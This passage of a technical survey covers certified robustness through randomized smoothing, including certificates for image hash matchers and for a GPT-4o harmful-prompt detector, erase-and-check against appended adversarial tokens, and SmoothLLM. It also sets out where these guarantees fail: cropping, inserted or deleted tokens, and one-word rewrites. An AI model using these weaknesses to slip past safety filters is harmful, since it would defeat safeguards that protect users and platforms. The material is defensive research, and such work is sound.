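The defense's biggest drawback for some hashes is that they miss more copies with ordinary edits. For SSCD, it raised the share of copies missed from 2% to 79.3% after a slight crop, and from 1.3% to 69% after a 2-degree rotation. An attacker could evade this matcher just by cropping the image. The certificate doesn't cover cropping or rotation, because even a slight crop usually changes an image by far more than 0.3 in the l2 norm.

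Hardening also changes how the published image looks. Hardened images had an average SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, of 0.987 for C-PDQ but only 0.700 for DINOHash, with visible differences in texture. Sun and colleagues note that weaker hardening would preserve more of the image but give less protection. The protection also depends on the attacker never obtaining the original version, so the results for the vote alone are a better guide for banned images that are already circulating.

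The vote takes much more computing than ordinary matching. A platform normally hashes an upload once, while DualShield makes 5,100 noisy comparisons to certify one pair. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples on a single graphics card of the time. Classifying an image without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%.

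### Systems that were not built for noise

Smoothing works only if the original system usually answers correctly on noisy inputs. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy images, but a customer cannot train a rented model this way. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an unmodified classifier, and uses this method to certify online vision services. The results were almost as good as those of classifiers trained on noisy images when the denoiser was trained with access to the classifier's internals, but worse without that access.

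*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) confirms that the certificate remains valid when a denoiser is added. The proof assumes nothing about the original system, so the denoiser and classifier can be treated as one system. A bad denoiser reduces p, and therefore the radius, but cannot make the certificate invalid.

### Adding a detector that can reject

The matcher has only two answers, but smoothing also works for a classifier with a detector, which gives each noisy copy either a label or a rejection. Suppose the smoothed system returns a label only if that label wins more than half of all votes, and otherwise rejects the input. The bound below is newly derived from the likelihood-ratio argument; Cohen and colleagues do not state it.

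An accepted error now requires a wrong label to win more than half the votes. Let w be the probability that a noisy copy of the clean input x gets any wrong label. The most harmful arrangement again puts these errors in a half-space, this time on the side towards which the attacker moves. A change of size ‖δ‖ can therefore raise their probability to at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(w) + ‖δ‖/σ ).

This stays at or below ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is at most σΦ⁻¹(1 − w). If the correct label wins more than half the votes on x itself, then

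R_det(x) ≥ σΦ⁻¹(1 − w).

Suppose 60% of noisy copies get the correct label, the detector rejects 38%, and 2% get a wrong label that the detector accepts. The radius with detection is then at least σΦ⁻¹(0.98), or 2.05σ. If rejections counted as errors, the correct label would have to keep more than half the votes, and the certified radius would be only σΦ⁻¹(0.60), or 0.25σ. An attacker may therefore be able to force a rejection with a change only slightly larger than 0.25σ, but needs a change larger than 2.05σ to get a wrong answer accepted.

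Requiring a label to get more than half the votes increases the guaranteed radius. If the system instead returned the most common answer, a wrong label could win with just over a third of the votes when the correct label and rejections split the rest evenly. The same argument would guarantee a radius of only 1.62σ.

A customer can use this bound without knowing how the detector works. For each noisy copy, the customer runs the classifier, checks whether the detector accepts the copy, and counts the results. The calculation uses an upper confidence bound on w and a lower confidence bound on the correct label's share, and the permitted chance of error has to cover both. Unlike a certificate for the classifier alone, this one accounts for the detector's rejections, but it applies only to the smoothed combination of the two.

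The main practical risk is that the detector flags the noise itself. If it rejects more than half of the noisy copies of a legitimate input, no label can get a majority, and the radius with detection is zero. This seems quite likely for detectors trained to spot altered images. A denoiser might help, but the detector might also react to traces left by the denoiser.

*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) takes a related approach to classifiers that abstain when their own uncertainty is high. It derives one radius within which the prediction stays the same and confident, and another within which it either stays the same or becomes uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the second radius was up to 20.93% larger than the radius of a model that could not abstain. This gain is much smaller than the one in the example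 above, partly because the example compares two ways of counting rejections in one system, rather than a model that can abstain with one that cannot. The example's detector also catches nearly all of the errors that noise causes.

### Replacing most of the sampling with a trained estimator

Several methods reduce the number of samples per input. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, go further and use none for new inputs. Their method works in three steps:

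1. For each training image, run the classifier on up to 10,000 noisy copies and record the share of votes for each label.
2. Train a second network, the surrogate, to predict these shares from the clean image.
3. On separate calibration images, compare the surrogate's top share with a lower confidence bound from real sampling, and choose an offset large enough to correct most overestimates.

For a new image, RRISE runs the surrogate once, subtracts the offset from the largest share the surrogate predicts, and puts the result into the formula for R. If the surrogate predicts 0.93 and the offset is 0.05, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.88), or 1.17σ, compared with 1.48σ without the offset. An offset of 0.05 would also limit every radius to 1.64σ, because the predicted share cannot exceed 1.

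RRISE correctly classified and certified fewer test images at some positive radius than full sampling did with 10,000 samples per image. The difference was 0.19 to 0.84 percentage points across four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, the shares were 70.26% and 70.88%. These shares do not show how much the offset reduces large radii. Preparing the surrogate takes so much computation that RRISE uses less in total than full sampling only after about 50,000 to 100,000 new images.

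RRISE gives a weaker guarantee than ordinary sampling. Sampling controls the chance of a wrong certificate for each input separately, while RRISE controls it only on average over new inputs from the same distribution as the calibration images. The surrogate could therefore overestimate the radius of one kind of image every time. The main experiments permitted a failure rate of 25%, which is far too high for a security claim. Park and colleagues used the same rate for the sampling methods to make the comparison fair, and also tested stricter rates down to 1%.

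The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the surrogate. If the certified radius at x is positive, then with the stated probability the surrogate gives the same label at x as the smoothed classifier, and the smoothed classifier keeps that label throughout the radius. But an attacker submits an altered input x′, and a system that answers with the surrogate may mislabel x′ even though the smoothed classifier would not. The average guarantee does not cover this case, because the attacker chose x′ rather than drawing it from the calibration distribution. A system that needs protection from attackers therefore still has to take a vote on each input it receives.

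### Small changes to every pixel

Gaussian noise suits the l2 norm. Text requires noise that changes whole tokens, and no kind of noise works well for the l-infinity norm in high dimensions. As with Counter-Attack's l2 check, an l2 certificate of radius R on an input of d numbers covers l-infinity changes only up to R/√d. For the image matcher, √d is about 887, so the radius of 0.2993 shrinks to 0.00034, less than a tenth of one brightness step.

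*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that other noise distributions cannot do much better than Gaussian noise. If a distribution guarantees a fixed l-infinity radius for every classifier, its noise variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixels. The l-infinity radius obtained by dividing the Gaussian l2 radius by √d is therefore close to the best that smoothing can certify. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each pixel.

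Certifying the common l-infinity limit of 8/255 for the matcher's images would require an l2 radius of about 27.8. Even with 100,000 unanimous answers, σ would have to be about 7.3, which is more than seven times the range from black to white and too much noise for any hash to match an image.

Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. If doubling an image's width and height allowed σ to double, the l-infinity radius would stay the same, because √d also doubles. But clipping the noisy colours to the range from 0 to 1 destroys more information as σ increases. The proof by Blum and colleagues applies only to guarantees that hold for every classifier. A method that used specific knowledge of the classifier might do better, but a customer who can't inspect the detector doesn't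 have that knowledge.

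## Certifying a text safety detector behind an API

Tokens are discrete, so Gaussian noise cannot change them slightly as it does an image's pixel values. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) originally included certificates based on Gaussian smoothing, but a later version dropped them because their assumptions had not been validated for attacks that change tokens. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses noise that changes whole tokens to certify a detector of harmful prompts built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that outsiders can use only through an API.

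### The noisy detector

The detector is GPT-4o with written instructions to answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" to a user's request, and to answer "Safe" if the request is unclear. The smoothed version handles each noisy copy of a prompt in three steps:

1. Change each token independently with probability β. Random masking puts a mask symbol in its place. Random replacement puts in another token, drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.
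2. Run a purifier, a separate language model that tries to restore the original text.
3. Ask GPT-4o whether the restored text is harmful.

Let p be the probability that these steps end in "Unsafe". The smoothed detector flags the prompt if p is at least a threshold τ, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.000046. It therefore flags a prompt if GPT-4o would flag at least 46 in a million noisy copies, whereas the image matcher in the previous section needed more than half of the votes.

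The distance between two prompts is the number of tokens that differ, so an attacker may replace tokens but not insert or delete them. As with the image matcher, computing the certificate requires only the service's answers, and the certificate covers only the smoothed system, which here includes the purifier.

### Finding the worst possible detector

Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens of a harmful prompt x and gets x′. For every noisy text z, the customer can calculate P(z | x), the probability that the noise turns x into z, and likewise P(z | x′). The customer doesn't know which texts GPT-4o flags and learns only the total flagged share p from sampling. The certificate must therefore hold for the worst detector that fits p, the one that flags the smallest share of noisy texts after the attack.

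Chen and colleagues treat the search for this detector as a fractional knapsack problem. Each text z is an item with weight P(z | x) and value P(z | x′). The goal is to fill the knapsack to a total weight of exactly p with the lowest possible total value. Taking part of an item means the detector flags that text only some of the time.

A greedy method solves the problem exactly. It sorts the texts by P(z | x′) / P(z | x), the likelihood ratio from the Gaussian derivation, and takes those with the lowest ratios until their total weight reaches p. The method is optimal by the same exchange argument, and the bound is tight in the same sense.

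If GPT-4o always gave the same answer to the same text, every item would be either included whole or left out, and this 0–1 version of the problem could give a better bound. Chen and colleagues don't use it in their experiments because the number of cases can grow exponentially.

Listing every text would also be infeasible, but texts with the same ratio between the two probabilities can share one entry. Each token the attacker leaves unchanged contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so these factors cancel in the ratio. The worst case therefore depends on how many tokens the attacker replaces, not on which ones or on the prompt's length.

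### The masking formula

With random masking, only two ratios matter. If the noise masks all d replaced tokens, the noisy text is equally likely to have come from x or from x′, so the ratio is 1. This happens with probability β^d. If at least one of the original tokens remains visible, the text cannot have come from x′, so the ratio is 0. The worst detector puts as many of its flags as possible on texts with ratio 0, which never occur after the attack. Therefore

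flagged share after the attack ≥ p − (1 − β^d).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the attacker replaces two tokens. The noise masks both tokens in 1% of copies. If GPT-4o flags 99.5% of the original prompt's copies, the attack can lower that rate by at most 99 percentage points. GPT-4o therefore still flags at least 0.5% of the altered prompt's copies, which is far above the threshold. If it flags only 98% of the original copies, the formula provides no guarantee.

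A radius of d requires p to be at least 1 − β^d + τ. The table gives this requirement for β = 0.1 and τ = 0.000046.

| Certified radius | Chance that the noise masks every replaced token | Required p | Misses allowed per million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.900046 | 99,954 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.990046 | 9,954 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.999046 | 954 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.999946 | 54 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 1.000036 | impossible |

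One million unanimous answers give a lower confidence bound on p of about 0.999995 at 99% confidence, which is enough to certify a radius of 4. More samples would not certify a radius of 5, because the noise masks all five tokens less often than the threshold requires. A threshold of 0.1 certifies nothing, because the noise masks a single replaced token in only 10% of copies. The guaranteed share could reach 0.1 only if p were exactly 1, which sampling cannot prove.

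Increasing β hides the attacker's tokens more often, but it also hides the evidence that the prompt is harmful. With Llama-3-8B, a smaller open model, as the detector, the average radius under masking fell from 1.82 at β = 0.1 to 0.86 at β = 0.75. At β = 0.75, a prompt needs a p of only about 0.44 for a radius of 2, but the average of 0.86 implies that more than half of the prompts had a lower p.

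### Random replacement

Random replacement can produce the attacker's token, so every noisy text is still possible after the attack. But with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and β = 0.1, the chance of producing one particular token is about 1 in 500,000. The certificate is therefore almost the same as for masking.

For the same p, Chen and colleagues prove that random replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking, except at values of β extremely close to 1. The proof shows that random replacement is equivalent to masking followed by further random changes that don't depend on the original prompt, and such changes cannot make x and x′ easier to tell apart. The advantage rarely matters at this vocabulary size. When they compared the two formulas, the radii differed in only one of twelve cases, where they were 2 and 1.

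In practice, p differs between the two kinds of noise because mask symbols mark the gaps for the purifier, while randomly replaced words look like part of the text.

### The certified radii

Chen and colleagues certified 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with β = 0.1 and one million noisy copies of each. They computed a 99% lower confidence bound on p for each request separately, so if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 bounds is too high could be as large as 39%. The table gives the average certified radii in tokens for four models used as detectors.

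| Detector | Random masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens an attacker could replace before a request stopped being harmful. This semantic limit averaged 2.12 tokens, slightly more than the average GPT-4o radius of 2.02. The radius may still exceed the limit for some prompts and fall well short of it for others.

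Testing with stronger white-box attacks left most of the deterministic defences tested with nearly 0% robustness, but its results for randomised defences were too loose to be informative.

### A threshold of 46 in a million

The radii depend heavily on the threshold. Chen and colleagues recalculated them at higher thresholds for Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-4o together, using the answers they had already collected.

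| Threshold | Average radius, masking | Average radius, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 or 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first three increases makes one more radius impossible, starting with 4. The sizes of the drops suggest that about a quarter of the prompt-detector pairs had a radius of 4 and most of the others had a radius of 1. Using 10,000 samples instead of a million also lowers the masking average to 1.39, because 10,000 unanimous answers cannot certify a radius of 4. Using 100,000 samples gives the same averages as using a million.

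Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless questions from MTBench, a set of prompts for evaluating chatbots. They drew 100,000 noisy copies of each question. If the detector flags none of a question's copies, the true share it would flag is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence, and they used this number as the threshold. They acknowledge that this is not an independent estimate of the false-positive rate, because they chose the threshold on the same questions and the confidence applies to each question separately.

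There is reason to expect a higher false-positive rate in use. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a detector built on the smaller GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts. If such a detector always wrongly flagged the same few prompts, its smoothed version would probably still have a false-positive rate of around 0.7% at the threshold of 0.000046. If instead each noisy copy of every harmless prompt had a 0.7% chance of being flagged, the smoothed detector would flag every harmless prompt, because 0.7% is about 150 times the threshold. Real detectors probably fall between these extremes, and GPT-4o with its more cautious instructions may do better. A customer would have to measure the rate on new prompts like those its users send.

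### What it costs to use the certificate

The low threshold also means that running the certified detector takes a lot of computation. After an attack within the certified radius, the share of noisy copies guaranteed to be flagged may be as low as 46 in a million. At that rate, checking one noisy copy of each prompt would catch the attack about once in 22,000 attempts. A 99% chance of at least one flag would require checking about 100,000 copies of every incoming prompt.

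Blocking a prompt after a single flag among 100,000 copies would create more false positives. If GPT-4o flagged one in a million copies of a harmless prompt, a rate far below the threshold, this rule would still block the prompt about 10% of the time.

If each API call cost a twentieth of a cent, for example, certifying one prompt with a million copies would cost $500 and screening one incoming prompt with 100,000 copies would cost $50. Chen and colleagues report that computing their full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 graphics cards.

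When masking is used, there is a cheaper method for short prompts. A 16-token prompt has only 65,536 masked versions, so if the purifier and the detector always give the same output for the same input, the customer can check every version once and calculate p exactly. A 33-token prompt has more than eight billion versions.

### Token counts and meaning

Replacing one word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" asks for help with a crime, but "How do I get into my own email account?" does not. A detector that judged both correctly would have a radius of 0 on the first question, because it would let through a prompt one word away.

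Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens that must lose their information before a request stops being harmful. A detector that always judges meaning correctly can therefore have a radius of at most K − 1. They estimated K themselves for each of the 50 prompts, without independent annotators, so the average limit of 2.12 is only a rough guide.

The masking formula is closely connected to this limit. The noise masks all K critical tokens with probability β^K. The remaining text then no longer shows harmful intent, so a detector that judges it correctly will not flag it, and p is at most 1 − β^K. Certifying a radius of K would require p to be at least 1 − β^K + τ, which exceeds that maximum. Masking can therefore certify a radius of K only if the detector flags some texts that have lost their harmful meaning.

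This seems to have happened when Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the purifier. In a test with masking and Llama-3-8B as the detector, the average radius rose from 1.82 to 2.76, above the estimated limit of 2.12. They explain that GPT-4o can guess a harmful-looking request from the surrounding words even when the critical words are missing. The detector could then block a harmless prompt from a user who never wrote those words.

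A larger certified radius is not always better for a safety filter. A certified radius of 2 around a harmful prompt means that the filter flags every prompt within two tokens of it, including the harmless ones. The MTBench questions are a poor test for this kind of false positive, because ordinary questions are unlikely to be within two tokens of an AdvBench request.

### Longer prompts

To test longer inputs, Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times within one prompt. An attacker must then remove the harmful meaning from every repetition, so the semantic limit grows quickly. The table gives average radii for Llama-3-8B with masking.

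| Repetitions | Radius at β = 0.1 | Radius at β = 0.25 | Estimated semantic limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 | 14.60 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the noise, which they say is more likely to remove necessary information from a longer request. Their formula suggests that the threshold is the cause instead. Repeated requests should be easier to detect, because the noise is less likely to mask every critical token when there are more of them. But the threshold limits the radius to 4 at β = 0.1 and to 7 at β = 0.25, however long the prompt is, and the averages for five repetitions are just below these limits.

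Certifying 14 tokens at β = 0.25 would require a threshold below four in a billion. Calibrating that threshold in the same way would take more than a billion noisy copies of each harmless question. A larger β raises the limit with less computation, and the results at β = 0.25 are better for the repeated prompts but worse for the single ones. Repetition is also an unusually favourable way to lengthen a prompt, because a natural long prompt might mention the harmful goal only once, and its semantic limit would then stay low.

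### Erasing tokens instead of masking them

An attacker who only adds text to a harmful request is much easier to guard against. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a method for this case called erase-and-check. For an attack that adds up to 20 tokens at the end, the method runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed 20. If the filter flags any of these 21 texts, the method flags the prompt.

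If the attacker appends seven tokens to a harmful request, erasing the last seven restores the request exactly. So if the filter flags the original request, the method also flags the attacked version, whatever the seven tokens are. Certifying a request takes only one query if the filter always gives the same answer to the same text. If the answers vary, the probability that the filter flags the original is a lower bound on the probability that the method flags the attacked version.

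The method works with a filter accessed through an API. Kumar and colleagues tested it with Llama 2, an open language model, and with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. Llama 2 flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 held out for testing. These percentages are also the certified detection rates.

More checks make false positives more likely, because one wrong answer is enough to flag a harmless prompt. For example, erasing the end of "How do I kill a Python process?" leaves "How do I kill". With 20 erased tokens, the Llama 2 version still passed 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version passed 98%. However, these prompts came from ChatGPT and covered subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie, so they were probably easier than many real requests.

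The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can scatter added tokens anywhere in the prompt, because the method then has to try erasing every set of tokens up to the permitted size. For a 22-token prompt and up to six added tokens, this means 110,056 checks. The DistilBERT version took an average of 28 seconds per prompt with six erased tokens.

Erase-and-check and masking both use a very low threshold for flagging a prompt, because a majority rule would certify much less. Kumar and colleagues show that when erase-and-check erases up to 20 tokens, it can certify 20 added tokens under its original rule, but at most 10 if most of the shortened texts must be flagged.

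The guarantee does not apply if the attacker changes even one token of the original request. The masking certificate covers replaced tokens but not added or deleted ones. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt.

### A separate certificate for the end of the prompt

Chen and colleagues also report an average radius of 6.41 tokens for Llama-3-8B in what they call a suffix setting, but this radius is not comparable with a 20-token guarantee from erase-and-check. They keep the first ten tokens of the prompt fixed, append 20 repetitions of a padding string, and apply noise to everything after the first ten tokens. The radius is the number of tokens in that noisy part that an attacker may replace.

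This certificate does not cover insertions of any length, deletions, or changes to the first ten tokens. Kumar and colleagues count an average of about 16 tokens in AdvBench requests, so these fixed tokens often contain most of the request. In this setting, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o only as the purifier and kept Llama-3-8B as the detector. The average radius was 6.30 tokens under masking and 1.28 under random replacement.

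The threshold again determines most of the result.

| β | Largest radius possible at this threshold | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.87 | 3.72 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 6.57 | 6.41 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 12.35 | 11.47 |

At β = 1, the noise removes everything after the first ten tokens. The detector then either flags those tokens, which gives an infinite radius, or misses them. Chen and colleagues report an infinite average radius, but a single infinite radius is enough to produce that result. They warn that a large radius can be misleading here, because an attacker can add a few words, such as "Do not answer this", that arguably make the request harmless.

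### Newer certificates for text

A majority rule can work for text if the detector recognises a harmful prompt from a small part of it. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps a random selection of k tokens, uses a specially tuned language model to judge them, and repeats this many times. If a prompt has 16 tokens, each selection keeps four, and an attacker replaces two, then 55% of selections contain neither replaced token. The attack can therefore change at most 45% of the answers, so the majority will still flag the prompt if the model flagged more than 95% of selections from the original.

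The condition printed in the paper's algorithm seems too lenient. If half of the selections avoid the replaced tokens, it accepts any majority, but an attacker who controls the other half could reduce a 60% majority to 10%. The method also relies on tuning, and customers of a hidden detector can't retrain it to judge a text from four of its 16 tokens. The Llama-3-8B results at β = 0.75 suggest that an untuned model may do this poorly.

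Some researchers instead make assumptions about the attacks. SmoothLLM defends a model by randomly changing characters in copies of a prompt. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives it a certificate by assuming that changing at least k characters of the attacker's added text stops the attack with probability at least 1 − ε. Suppose a prompt has 20 characters, ten of them the attacker's, and SmoothLLM changes four. At least two of the changes fall in the attacker's text 71% of the time. With k = 2 and ε = 0.05, the changes stop the attack in at least 67% of copies.

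One can estimate k and ε from known attacks, but an adaptive attacker can search for text that still works after several characters change. The result is therefore a prediction about attacks like those in the data, not a lower bound on the worst-case radius. Chen and colleagues certify SmoothLLM without relying on k and ε, by treating it as random replacement of characters. With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius was 3.84 characters, which is shorter than many words.

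Other work changes the noise. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces masked words with words of similar meaning, which should leave more of the request intact for the detector. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes tokens at an adaptable rate instead of masking them. Chen and colleagues suggest that covering insertions and deletions may require noise that changes the length of the text, as deletion does. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses masking and random replacement in certificates for attacks that combine different kinds of perturbation. Its text calculation also depends only on the number of changed tokens, so replacing "neighbour's" with "own" counts the same as any other one-token change.

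## How far radii vary between inputs, training runs and attacks

The GPT-4o detector's certified radius of about two tokens is an average over 50 prompts, and a higher threshold would have reduced it to zero. A published radius also depends on which inputs the evaluators chose, on the training run that produced the system and, if the radius is an attack bound, on luck in the search. Any of these can change which of two systems looks more robust.

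### Summaries that disagree

Evaluators usually compare two systems by reducing each system's radii, measured on many inputs, to one number. This number can be the minimum radius, the mean radius or a quantile, which is the distance that a stated share of the radii fall below. The median, for example, is the 50% quantile. Evaluators can also report robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs whose radius exceeds a fixed distance. The table applies these summaries to two invented systems tested on the same five inputs.

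| | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radii | 1, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 4, 4, 5, 20 | |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | B |
| Median | 6 | 4 | A |
| Mean | 5 | 7 | B |
| Robust accuracy at 3.5 | 60% | 80% | B |
| Robust accuracy at 5.5 | 60% | 20% | A |

B has the larger mean only because of one input with a radius of 20. Without each system's largest radius, A has the larger mean, at 4.25 compared with 3.75. Which system has the higher robust accuracy depends on the distance chosen.

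The best summary of the radii depends on what the attacker needs. If success on any input is enough, the minimum matters most, because the attacker can look for the weakest input. But the minimum can only fall as evaluators test more inputs, so a minimum over 50 inputs is not comparable with one over 1,000. If the attacker has to alter a particular input, such as one banned image, the minimum over other images is of little use. The mean seems the least useful for security, because a few very robust inputs can keep it high even when many others are weak.

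Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, recommend a low quantile. At the 5% quantile, their margin is the largest distance that 95% of correctly classified inputs withstand. They argue that an operator is more likely to know an acceptable failure rate than an acceptable perturbation size. This argument is good when inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker may be able to search for the other 5%.

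They also leave out inputs that the network already misclassifies. If rejected clean inputs count as having a radius of zero, a system whose detector rejects more than 5% of clean inputs has a 5% quantile radius of zero, however robust it is on the rest.

### The spread across inputs

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, studied the whole distribution of radii. They used 12 MNIST networks common in verification research, all trained without any defence. For each network, they measured the radii of the correctly classified images among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images.

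The search covered l-infinity distances from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, testing two distances at a time. A proof of robustness at the larger distance also settles the smaller one, and an adversarial example at the smaller distance also settles the larger, so whichever query finishes first may make the other unnecessary. For the training images, the search still took an average of about 3.5 processor hours for each pair of image and network. If the verifier failed at some distance, the image was kept and the largest distance already proven was recorded, whereas UG100 dropped its unsolved images. Such failures loosened the result in only 2.6% of cases.

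The networks' ranking reversed as the distance grew, much as it does for the invented systems. At a distance of 0.012, which many papers use, one network withstood every perturbation on 100% of its training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first did so on 49% and the second on 66%. Bosman and colleagues found no clear relationship between a network's minimum radius and its median.

They also tested whether the radii follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The test did not reject this for 11 of the 12 networks. If the radii were log-normal, evaluators could estimate a low quantile from fewer radii by fitting the curve. However, about 100 images per network is a fairly small sample for detecting a mismatch, and the test is least sensitive at the extremes, where the weakest inputs are. For most of the networks they trained on adversarial examples,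 the radii did not fit a log-normal distribution, so the shortcut may not work for defended systems. A log-normal distribution also cannot include the zero radii that a detector creates.

An image's radius depends on the network as well as the image. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by radius for each network and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across pairs of networks, the correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. For one pair, it was 0.74 on training images and 0.27 on test images. An evaluator who uses a substitute network to find the weakest inputs may therefore miss those of the real network.

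Radii also differ between classes of input. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues (2024) found significant differences in radii between the digits in most of their MNIST cases. A test set with few examples of the weakest digit would make a network look more robust than it is.

### What a sample of inputs can establish

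Suppose a system withstands every perturbation up to some distance on all of 50 randomly chosen inputs. If a share p of all inputs would fail, the chance that 50 random ones all pass is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058.

A test of 50 inputs without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that at most 5.8% of inputs fail, or about one in 17. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 inputs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. If 5 of the 50 inputs fail, the 95% interval for the true share of failures runs from about 3% to 22%.

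The limit of 5.8% does not hold if the evaluator has only run attacks, because they may have missed failures. It also requires the inputs to be a random sample of those the system will receive. The first 100 images in a file are a random sample only if the file is in random order.

Quantiles have sampling error too. Kielhöfer and colleagues give a rule for calculating a 95% interval without assumptions about the distribution. For the 5% quantile of 100 radii, the interval runs from the second-smallest radius to the eleventh-smallest. For 20 radii, the rule gives the smallest and the fourth-smallest, but this interval contains the true quantile only 63% of the time, because 36% of random samples of 20 contain no input from the weakest 5%. It takes at least 72 radii for the smallest to be below the 5% quantile with 97.5% confidence.

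In their tests on three MNIST networks, this method needed at least 200 radii to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, and it was unreliable with fewer than 20. Assuming that the radii follow a log-normal distribution reduced this to about 100. The estimates were accurate even for the network for which Bosman and colleagues had rejected that distribution, so a modest mismatch may not matter much, but three networks are too few to establish how large a mismatch would make the estimates inaccurate.

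### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In training, it can determine a network's initial weights and the order of the training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, varying only the seed. They trained another ten, with the same four-layer architecture, to recognise frost in a NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory dataset of photographs of the surface of Mars.

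Le and Cao then ran the α,β-CROWN verifier on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes for each image at each distance. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, across the ten networks, of the share of images certified. The last column compares each network's score on the first 50 images with its score on the other 50.

| Images | l-infinity distance | Mean certified share | Standard deviation, points | Correlation between halves |
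|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

The standard deviation in ordinary accuracy was 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images. Both are far smaller than 28.9 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a set accuracy (99.4% on MNIST).

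The radii may also vary much less than the certified shares do. The mean share on MNIST falls by 59 points between 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001, so a network whose radii were all 0.001 larger than another's could certify roughly 30 points more. The standard deviation of 28.9 points at 0.007 might therefore come from differences of about 0.001 in the radii, or 14%. That difference is still meaningful, but reporting each network's median radius would have made the variation look far less extreme.

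Timeouts may also explain part of the spread, because a network that is hard to verify gets a low certified share even if its radii are large. Attacking the uncertified images would have shown how much of the spread came from differences in radii.

Le and Cao compare their results with 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reports confidence intervals. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, less than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. Le and Cao urge researchers to report confidence intervals, concluding that such improvements are probably unconvincing without them.

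The recommendation is sound, but the comparison doesn't show that the 11 improvements are due to luck. Le and Cao trained their networks with an ordinary loss, not for robustness, and certified training may well give steadier results. On the Mars images, the largest of their six standard deviations, 11.8 points, was significantly larger than the papers' second-largest improvement, 8.5 points (p = 0.046), but not significantly larger than the largest (p = 0.17). At the other five distances, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, smaller than several of the improvements.

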